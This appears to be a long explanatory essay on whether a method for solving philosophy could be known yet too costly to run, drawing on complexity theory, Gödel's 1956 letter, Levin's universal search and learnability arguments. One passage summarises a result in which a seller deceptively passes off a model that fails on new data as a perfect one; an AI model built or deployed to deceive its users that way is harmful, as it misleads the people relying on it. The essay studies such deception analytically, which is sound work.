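# Could a method for solving philosophy be known but too costly to run?

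## What a procedure for philosophy would be, and how computing costs are measured

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Some people who work on it hope for a metaphilosophical procedure, a method specified well enough to follow that would reliably answer philosophical questions if someone carried it out. Nobody has one, and if somebody finds one, it might take too long to use.

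Suppose a philosopher publishes a correct method for settling ethical questions. For each disputed question, the method lists the relevant principles, considers every way of accepting some and rejecting the rest, and scores each combination to find the right answer. If a hard question involves a hundred principles, a computer that scores a billion combinations a second would take about 40 trillion years to answer it, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

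The discovery cost is what it takes to find the procedure, and the execution cost is what it takes to run it on a given question. In this story someone has already found the procedure, so only the execution cost remains. A task is feasible if it fits within a stated budget of time, memory, computation or human labour, and the hundred-principle question is not feasible on any budget that humans will ever have. It would be strange to say that the philosopher had solved ethics, but also strange to call the discovery worthless, since the same method answers a thirty-principle question in about a second.

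### What it would mean to solve metaphilosophy

Most discussion of this topic starts from a standard set by the cryptographer Wei Dai. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai hopes for an understanding of what people are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, "on par with our current understanding" of what doing mathematics or science consists of, and ideally better. Dai's motive is the expectation that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would waste an astronomical amount of value if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. Dai also suspects that philosophy is computationally hard on almost any measure.

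It helps to ask what the understanding of mathematics amounts to. Logicians can write down axioms and rules of inference, and a proof is then a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules. A short computer program can check one. This is about as good as understanding of a discipline gets, and it leaves an endless supply of mathematical questions unanswered. So philosophy could meet Dai's standard and end up where mathematics is, with a clear account of what counts as an answer and a great many answers still out of reach. (Science is a less finished model. Dai mentions the trouble people have had in formalising induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, as a gap in what we understand about it.)

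In the comments under Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one reader found it plausible that there is no "correct" way of doing philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people make things up from their priors and surroundings. Dai granted that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. If that reader is right, the question of cost loses most of its point, because a procedure would have no right answers to reach. Another commenter thought that metaphilosophy covers everything conceivable, and that well-known results such as the halting problem therefore rule out a solution. That objection belongs to the theory of computation, and it proves less than the commenter thought.

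### Computable and undecidable problems

Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes an algorithm as a precisely specified list of instructions. Computer scientists use the word "problem" to mean a family of questions. For example, the problem "given a number, is it prime?" includes the question "Is 91 prime?" A problem is computable if a single algorithm gives the right answer to every question in the family after finitely many steps. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists.

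The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always answered this correctly. Then a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it will stop, and stops if H's answer is that it won't. Either way H is wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

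This rules out a procedure that answers every question, since some questions are about whether programs stop, but it doesn't rule out a procedure for the questions that philosophers ask. It also can't show that any single question is out of reach. A single yes-or-no question is always computable in a trivial sense, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct, even if we don't know which. Computability and the theory of computing costs both apply to families of questions, so anyone who wants to apply them to philosophy has to say what the family is.

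Mathematicians faced a similar question about their own field in the twentieth century. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any well-formed mathematical statement is true or false, a goal known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Gödel, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure could exist. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a 1956 letter in which Gödel asked John von Neumann about a more limited task, deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols in some fixed formal system. This task is computable, because a computer can write out every string of $n$ symbols, of which there are $2^n$ if the alphabet has two, and check whether any of them is a valid proof.

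So for proofs of bounded length, there is a well-known correct procedure that a student could program in an afternoon. For $n = 1000$ it must check $2^{1000}$ strings, and as Aaronson remarks, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes. This procedure is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary method for ethics. Gödel saw that the interesting question was whether a much faster method existed. He wrote that if a machine could do the job in roughly $n$ or $n^2$ steps, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

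### How running time grows

Complexity theory studies the resources that computations need. Aaronson argues that the gaps it deals with are so large that they amount to differences in kind, unlike the difference between ten seconds and twenty, which is a matter for engineers. Theorists track how the number of steps grows with the size of the question, written $n$. For a multiplication, $n$ might be the number of digits, and for the imaginary method above it was the number of principles. The times below are for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

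| Size of question | $n$ steps | $n^2$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 10$ | 10 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond |
| $n = 50$ | 50 nanoseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| $n = 100$ | 100 nanoseconds | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the last column. A machine a billion times faster would cut the bottom right entry to about 40,000 years, but increasing the question's size from 100 to 130 would cancel the entire gain.

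Theorists' main distinction is between polynomial growth ($n$, $n^2$, $n^3$ or any other fixed power) and exponential growth (such as $2^n$). They count polynomial algorithms as efficient. One reason is that the classification doesn't depend on details such as whether the machine has one memory tape or two, and a polynomial algorithm that calls another polynomial algorithm as a subroutine is still polynomial.

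The line between polynomial and exponential time is a rough guide to what anyone can run, and Aaronson gives exceptions himself. An algorithm that takes $n^{10000}$ steps is polynomial but hopeless to run, since even at $n = 2$ the number of steps has more than three thousand digits. One that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential but handles a question of size one billion in about 22,000 steps. Such algorithms seldom turn up in practice, which is why theorists have become comfortable treating "polynomial" as "feasible". But "polynomial" describes only how the number of steps grows with the size of the question, and whether an algorithm is feasible depends on how many steps we can run.

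### P, NP, NP-hard and PSPACE

A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the resources they need grow with the size of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard that proof is to find. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", and a common mistake is to read them as "non-polynomial".)

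*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, as it means looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow reports that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Problems whose answers can be found quickly are in P, and problems whose answers can be checked quickly are in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can find the answer quickly can check it quickly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

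A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists prove this by giving a quick way to turn any question in NP into a case of that problem. A fast algorithm for the problem would then give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The friends problem is NP-hard, and so are tens of thousands of others. An NP-hard problem need not be in NP itself, and some are much harder than any problem in NP.

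PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, unlike time, so it can test a candidate answer, erase its work and test the next in the same space, through exponentially many candidates. This is why PSPACE contains all of NP. Typical PSPACE problems resemble deciding whether the first player in a game can win however the opponent replies at each turn. A single winning line of play doesn't prove this, because a winning strategy has to cover every reply, and in general nobody knows how to write one down briefly enough to check.

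All these classes rest on worst-case analysis. A problem is in P only if some algorithm is fast on every question of each size. NP-hardness is a claim about a problem's hardest questions and implies nothing about a typical one. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms need roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities in the worst case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which $2^n$ has about 7,500 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 in March 2003. By that June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, and in May 2004 they closed the remaining gap and so proved that Helsgaun's tour was the best possible. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, far less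 time than $2^n$ steps would take.

The Swedish case also illustrates two kinds of claim. Anyone with the map could check the length of Helsgaun's tour. Proving that no shorter tour existed meant ruling out every alternative, which took another fourteen months of work. "This is a consistent moral theory" is closer to the first kind of claim, and "no other theory does better" is closer to the second.

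### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NP. The date matters because AI systems settled several related questions in the autumn. Fortnow now ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics, since the Riemann hypothesis left the list of open problems in November.

For a quarter of a century, researchers used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that problems are hard. It was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition names three switches and a setting for each, and is met if at least one of the three is set that way. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$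 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that also counts the solutions. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later.

The gain is smaller than it sounds. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent per switch shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and 0.84 for a trillion. The algorithm does not improve on known methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT multiplies the number of switches too much.

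The other result points towards hardness. In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recalls that people have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result shows that circuits that only add and multiply must grow faster than any polynomial to compute certain formulas. Ordinary computers may be far more powerful than these circuits, so Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concludes that P versus NP remains far out of reach.

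Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach to that. Aaronson has become more optimistic since OpenAI proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP itself. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that for the first time he feels a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Forecasts in this field have been unreliable this year. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, admits having predicted in January that another famous conjecture, the Unique Games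 Conjecture, would take ten to twenty more years to settle, but it was proved by October.

Even a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP would not settle which problems can be solved in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that if P ≠ NP, software could still work well on the cases people care about. So if someone shows that a philosophical method is NP-hard, no algorithm will be fast on all its cases unless P = NP. Philosophers would still have to examine the cases they bring to the method to find out whether those are among the hard ones.

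## Existing, known, runnable and trusted procedures compared

Someone who thinks that philosophy can be solved may mean that a correct procedure exists, that we know what it is, that we can run it, or that we have good reason to trust its answers. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but each can be true while the next is false.

Existence is the easiest of the four conditions to meet. A single yes-or-no question is always computable in a trivial sense, and so is a list of a hundred yes-or-no philosophical questions. If each has a right answer, one of $2^{100}$ short programs prints the right list in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows which one. Claiming that this procedure exists only means claiming that the questions have answers.

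### The conversation lookup table

Aaronson gives a larger example in his 2011 essay. Suppose that two people, A and B, never need to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before A is convinced that B is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length and what B would do next in each. A computer could in principle follow this table, and by doing so it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Aaronson concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to machines passing the test, it doesn't come from computability theory.

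Nobody could build the table. Even a version for conversations of 300 bits, about forty typed characters, would need $2^{300}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Looking up a reply would take little time, but the table would need too much memory to store and too much work to fill in. A procedure can need little of one resource and far too much of another, and it is runnable only if we have enough of all of them.

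Aaronson uses the table against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do things that no computer can. Penrose replied that we could just as well imagine computers that hold nothing but false theorems, and asked, "How are we to tell which computer to trust?" Aaronson calls this a retreat, because Penrose had promised a task that machines would fail and the table doesn't fail it. That seems right about Penrose's original claim, but his question matters a great deal for metaphilosophy. One possible table gives the replies of a wise philosopher, and another is just as fluent but wrong about ethics. The good table is no use to us if we can't tell which one it is.

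Aaronson thinks Penrose would have done better to conjecture that any program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which would make the table essentially the best one can do. This conjecture isn't trivially false, but there is no compelling evidence for it, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it while P ≠ NP remains unproved.

### Known primes

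It is harder to say what it takes to know a procedure, or anything else that we could in principle compute. In 2011 the largest known prime was $p = 2^{43112609} - 1$, which has almost 13 million digits. Aaronson asks what "known" means here. It can't mean that we have printed the digits, since most mathematicians would call $2^k - 1$ a known prime if they had a proof that it was prime, even if $k$ were so large that the digits would not fit in any computer on Earth. But it seems too weak to require only an expression that picks out exactly one number and a proof that the number is prime. Anyone could then have broken the record by writing "the first prime larger than $p$". A program can find this number by testing $p+1$, $p+2$ and so on, and the search must end because there is always a prime between $p$ and $2p$.

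Aaronson suggests that the difference is in how much computation is needed. We know an algorithm that takes $k$ and writes out the digits of $2^k - 1$ in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but we don't know a comparably fast algorithm that provably outputs the first prime after $2^k - 1$.

But nobody has proved that the next prime is close. Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between neighbouring primes with $n$ digits is never much more than $n^2$. If somebody proved this, the search would cover only about $n^2$ numbers. Each test takes polynomial time, so the whole search would too, and "the first prime larger than $p$" would then name a known prime by Aaronson's criterion. In 2011 the best bound on the gap, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis, was about $n2^{n/2}$. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that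 Levent Alpöge has since used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of that hypothesis. The bound therefore no longer depends on an assumption, but it is still exponential, so the next prime after $p$ still does not count as known.

The criterion gives the answers that people expect for both numbers. It would do less well if somebody proved Cramér's conjecture, because the next prime would immediately count as known although nobody would be any closer to writing it down. The fastest methods in general use take roughly $n^4$ steps to prove that a number with $n$ binary digits is prime. For a number of this size, checking one candidate would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ steps, or 110 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Aaronson's criterion depends on how running time grows, and a polynomial running time can still be infeasible.

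The criterion also works only if we treat the number as one of a family. The next prime is $p + c$ for some particular $c$. About one number in 30 million near $p$ is prime, so $c$ almost certainly has no more than nine digits. A short, fast program that prints $p + c$ therefore exists, but we can't write it until we find $c$. A fast procedure can thus be unknown only because of the work of finding it, even when the missing piece is very small.

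Philosophers often define things by description, as "the first prime larger than $p$" defines a number. One example is "the moral theory that fully informed and perfectly rational people would accept". Even if this picks out exactly one theory, and that theory is correct by definition, we still wouldn't know it in the sense that we know $p$.

### Gödel's letter and bounded proofs

The search through all proofs of up to $n$ symbols is a procedure that we know completely and can't run for large $n$. In the 1956 letter that raised the matter, Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, sets the question up as follows. Take a machine that decides, for any formula $F$ and any number $n$, whether $F$ has a proof of length $n$. Let $\psi(F,n)$ be the number of steps it needs, and let

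$$\varphi(n) = \max_F \psi(F,n),$$

so that $\varphi(n)$ is the cost for the worst formula. Gödel asks how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows for the best possible machine. He knew that it must grow at least in proportion to $n$, and trying every string gives an upper limit of roughly $2^n$. He also asks how far one can improve on exhaustive search for finite problems in general, and mentions testing whether a number is prime. For primes the answer turned out to be "enormously". Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test in 2002. For proofs, the question is equivalent to P versus NP.

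Gödel wrote that if $\varphi(n)$ grew like $n$ or $n^2$, we could choose $n$ so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no reason to think further about the problem. His conclusion depends on the search being complete, so that finding nothing means no proof of that length exists.

AI systems now find proofs without any such guarantee. In June, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argued that AI and other advances had already brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP. In October, OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published results on 372 of them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, gives an average of three hours of computing per solution. So part of what Gödel imagined has happened, although nobody has shown that $\varphi(n)$ grows slowly. But the model's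 failure on the other 3,600 or so problems is weak evidence about them, since it might succeed on another attempt. A similar machine for philosophy could be extremely useful, but we couldn't infer anything firm from the questions it left unanswered.

Von Neumann had already considered how much computation a known procedure needs. According to Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, he raised the matter in a 1949 letter to the logician J. C. C. McKinsey about Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for elementary algebra and geometry. Tarski's procedure correctly decides every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the words "all" and "some", which covers most of school geometry. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure for these statements takes exponential time on some of them, whether or not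 P equals NP. So Tarski found exactly the kind of procedure Hilbert wanted for this subject, but we know that some fairly short questions in it will always take too long to answer.

### Procedures that are cheap to run and too costly to find

So far the obstacle has been running the procedure, but it could instead be finding one. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, "but maybe not by a program that humans could ever *write*", as Aaronson puts it in a footnote.

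Programs like this seem to exist outside discussions of the mind. A cipher with a 256-bit secret key scrambles a message in microseconds. For a good cipher, someone who sees many messages together with their scrambled versions, but not the key, has no known way to reproduce the rule that is much better than trying about $10^{77}$ keys. In a small example from machine learning, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem of Blum and Rivest about a neural network with three units, two hidden and one for output. Running this network takes almost no work, but deciding whether any setting of its weights classifies a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and people train far larger networks every day.

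van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that human-like AI really is in this position. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with something a human did in it. Ingenia draws as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She has to find an algorithm $A$, with a description no longer than some limit $K$, that does better than guessing. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ the ones a human might show in situation $s$, and $p_A$ the probability that $A$ responds with something from $B_s$ when Ingenia draws a new situation at random. The requirement is that

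$$p_A - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Ingenia need only succeed some of the time, but she has to beat that chance by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, though no faster than one over a polynomial in $n$.

Most of the assumptions make her task easier: thought is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists; her data contain no errors; and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The algorithm she is looking for may be fast to run, which makes this Kalai's case, but the theorem is that no method can find it in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity such as reasoning. If that were right, nobody could hope to train a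 system to have human philosophical judgement by showing it examples of that judgement.

The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into Ingenia's problem. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, considers a set of strings, each labelled yes or no, and a limit on program size. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. To decide which case holds, we can give the labelled strings to Ingenia's learning method and test its output on fresh examples. If the output beats chance, some short program predicts the labels, and otherwise none does. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which almost all complexity theorists think is impossible, though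 nobody has proved that it is.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) makes the main objection, which is that $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can sample. The proof establishes that no method learns all of these distributions. It would be unchanged if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. It would then show that nobody can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks were doing well by 2012. It would equally show that nobody can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, and a learning method may suit that structure even if it would fail on arbitrary data.

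One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones whose outputs are as hard to learn as a cipher's. Guerzhoy doubts this would be enough. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

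The proof also depends on the size limit $K$. Hirahara remarks that in the hard cases it is easy to find some rule that fits the labels, using Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit them. A rule of this kind for $n$-bit strings takes about $n$ bits to write down, so the proof needs $K$ to be smaller than a single input, whereas a large language model is far longer than its prompts. Hardness results that put no such limit on the program have rested on assumptions from cryptography and related conjectures, and according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) the connection to NP-hardness "remains elusive".

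Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This seems too quick. Intractability is about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution only had to produce brains of one particular size, with four billion years and a planet to do it in. Aaronson noted in 2011 that theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate whether that is a reasonable amount of time. Evolution does show that a planet's resources were once enough to produce a mind, but not whether human engineers would need more or less.

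Kalai's suggestion remains possible, but nobody has turned it into a theorem about minds or philosophy. A short, fast and correct philosophical method could exist and never be found. A universal search, which tries every program in order of length, would eventually reach it, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the program.

### Procedures that run but give no reason for trust

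We can also have a procedure that takes little compute to run and still have no good reason to believe its output. *Spoofing Generalization* (2021) considers a seller who offers access to a model that fits its training data but may be useless on anything else. If the seller can compute for somewhat longer than the buyer, though still in polynomial time, the buyer can't tell this model from one that is perfect on new data, even if the buyer can ask it anything and knows the whole training set. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It concerns a seller who sets out to deceive, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are untrustworthy, but it shows that being able to run and test a procedure isn't always enough to justify trusting it.

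Mathematicians escape this problem because they don't need to trust whoever or whatever found a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, and as Mowshowitz notes, all three came from the group that had no proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every two seconds, forty hours a week, would take a person more than four and a half years, but nobody has to, because a program checks it. An answer is checkable if testing whether it is correct takes much less work than finding it. When answers are checkable, it hardly matters if the procedure that produced them is opaque or unreliable.

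Philosophy has nothing like Lean for most of its questions, because a computer can check that a conclusion follows from some premises, but the disputes are usually about the premises. Trust in a philosophical procedure would therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of why the procedure works. For example, everyone who understands Gödel's search accepts that it is correct, even for values of $n$ at which nobody will ever run it. Being feasible to run is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be trusted.

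### Three related distinctions

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Many people can swim but can't explain how, and someone who has memorised a swimming manual may still sink. A student who has programmed Gödel's search knows how to do every step of it and lacks only time, so a procedure that would take too long to run is not a case of knowing-that without knowing-how. Language models that state a method correctly and then get the steps wrong are closer to the person with the manual. Ryle's distinction is more useful for the opposite case. Good philosophers know how to do philosophy, at least to some extent, but part of Dai's complaint is that nobody can say what procedure they are following.

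Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, from *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), is a closer comparison. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it given limited memory, distractions and slips. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical English, but most people can't follow it without working it out on paper. They know the rules but have too little memory to apply them, much as with the proof search. Chomsky's competence is in a speaker's mind, though, and linguists infer it from performance, whereas a philosophical procedure could be written down for everyone to read without being part of anyone's mind. Van Rooij and colleagues are stricter than Chomsky about idealising. They hold that if a theory attributes to people a mental capacity that would be intractable to compute, the theory needs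 revising, because the people it describes have to exercise that capacity in practice.

Philosophical competence is the ability to reach good answers to philosophical questions, with confidence that matches the chance of being right. Despite its name, it belongs with what Chomsky calls performance, because it depends on being able to produce the answers in practice. Someone who had a perfect method but lacked the resources to run it would have gained little philosophical competence.

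In ethics the corresponding distinction is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics objected that nobody can work out the consequences of every alternative before acting. R. Eugene Bales answered in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971) that this objection confuses an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them, and that the account could be true even if it were useless as a method.

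Not every criterion comes with a procedure for applying it. "Has no divisors except 1 and itself" does, because there are only finitely many possible divisors to try. The utilitarian criterion of right action doesn't, because no amount of computing will reveal facts about the future for which we have no evidence. A known procedure that takes too long to run is therefore more than a criterion, since it would produce the answers given enough time.

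Anyone whose philosophical method is impractical to run can still give Bales's reply. They can keep the method as an account of which answers are right, and use rules that are easier to apply in everyday life. But they then need some reason to think that the easier rules usually agree with the method. They can't check this by running both on hard questions, but they can compare the two on questions small enough for the method, and hope that the agreement carries over to harder ones.

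## Ideal reasoners that are fully specified and cannot be run

Gödel's search through all proofs is one of several methods that people can write down completely but can't use. Computer scientists have since designed more ambitious ones, which would find any answer that a program can check, predict any pattern that a computer could produce, or act well in any world that a computer could simulate. These are the nearest things we have to a known method for solving philosophy that we can't use.

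### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, about problems where a fast program can check a proposed answer. He stated there that every such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a small added term. The paper did not indicate how to build one, as *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) points out, but the construction is simple.

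The algorithm runs every possible program at once. A program $p$ whose code is $l(p)$ bits long gets a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning of another's.) Whenever a program prints something, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct answer. Suppose that the best program for the job needs $t$ steps, including the check. After the whole search has taken $T$ steps, this program has had $2^{-l(p)}T$ of them, so the search finishes by the time

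$$T = 2^{l(p)} \cdot t.$$

The search doesn't require anyone to know which program is best. Theorists count it as optimal because the slowdown $2^{l(p)}$ is the same for every question, regardless of length.

If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, the search is slower than that program by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. A job that the program would finish in one second would take the search about $10^{301}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. The search is practical for very short programs. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 12 days to find the output of a 30-bit program that needs a million steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reports that researchers have used versions of the search on rather difficult machine-learning problems.

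Luca Trevisan asked in 2010 whether the slowdown could be polynomial in the length of the program instead of exponential, according to ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, an index of papers in complexity theory. It can't, unless P = NP. If a 3-SAT question has a solution $w$, one of the competing programs just prints $w$. That program is barely longer than $w$ and runs almost instantly, so a search with only a polynomial slowdown would find $w$ in polynomial time. Conversely, if P = NP, Levin's search is already a polynomial-time method for finding solutions wherever they exist, and we have had it since 1973 without being able to tell by running it.

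Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constant has to be so large. Our brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet we prove Fermat's theorem, so he infers that we must have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in. Each wasted bit in the programming language doubles the search time, so the search needs a language in which useful ideas are very short. Levin suspects that our brains have one, though he calls this "just a feeling". Trained mathematicians seem to think in such a language, but it took centuries to develop and takes years to learn. Some of the search time they save was therefore spent earlier, on discovering the language.

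Levin's approach also gives a difficulty to a single question, whereas ordinary complexity theory deals only with families of questions. For an answer $w$ to a question $x$, the difficulty is

$$Kt(w|x) = \min_p \,\bigl(l(p) + \log_2 T_p\bigr),$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $w$ from $x$, and $T_p$ is the time that $p$ takes, including the check. The search finds every answer of difficulty up to $k$ within about $2^k$ steps. We can then ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem in particular. Philosophers who want to know the cost of one famous question would need a measure like this, although the figure depends on the programming language.

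They would also need a way to check answers. Without one, the search would accept the first thing any program printed. Many disputed questions in philosophy have only a few candidate answers, so with a reliable test we could try them all by hand. A panel of philosophers could serve as the test, but the search would then find the quickest argument that convinces the panel, right or wrong, and the panel would have to read an astronomical number of bad arguments first. Levin's search doesn't give us a method for philosophy unless philosophical answers can be checked, and most of them can't.

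Some philosophical problems have checkable solutions. If someone writes a set of moral principles in a logical language, and the principles contradict one another, a derivation of the contradiction can be checked. Levin's search would find one within a constant factor of the best possible time.

### Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems

Marcus Hutter's own algorithm also works when answers can't be checked. It needs a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that computes the right answers. The algorithm uses a tenth of its time to search through all possible proofs in a formal system for proofs that some program meets the specification within some time bound. It uses another tenth to calculate those bounds for the question at hand. It uses the remaining eight tenths to run the program that currently has the best bound, with a time allowance that doubles until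 a program finishes.

Let $p$ be any program that provably meets the specification within a provable time bound $t_p(x)$ for question $x$. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound. For long questions the first term usually dominates, so the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the best program with such proofs. But $c_p$ and $d_p$ are both enormous. If the proof about $p$ is $L$ bits long, $c_p$ is roughly $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$, which comes to about $10^{309}$ steps for a proof of only 1,000 bits. The algorithm pays $c_p$ only once if it remembers how far it has got through the proofs. In effect, it turns the discovery cost into a single payment that nobody can make, and keeps the execution cost low from then on.

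Hutter's example was matrix multiplication. In 2002 nobody knew how fast the best method was, but on large enough matrices his algorithm would take at most five times as long as any method with the required proofs. Its running time therefore grows no faster than that of any such method, though nobody could learn the best growth rate from it.

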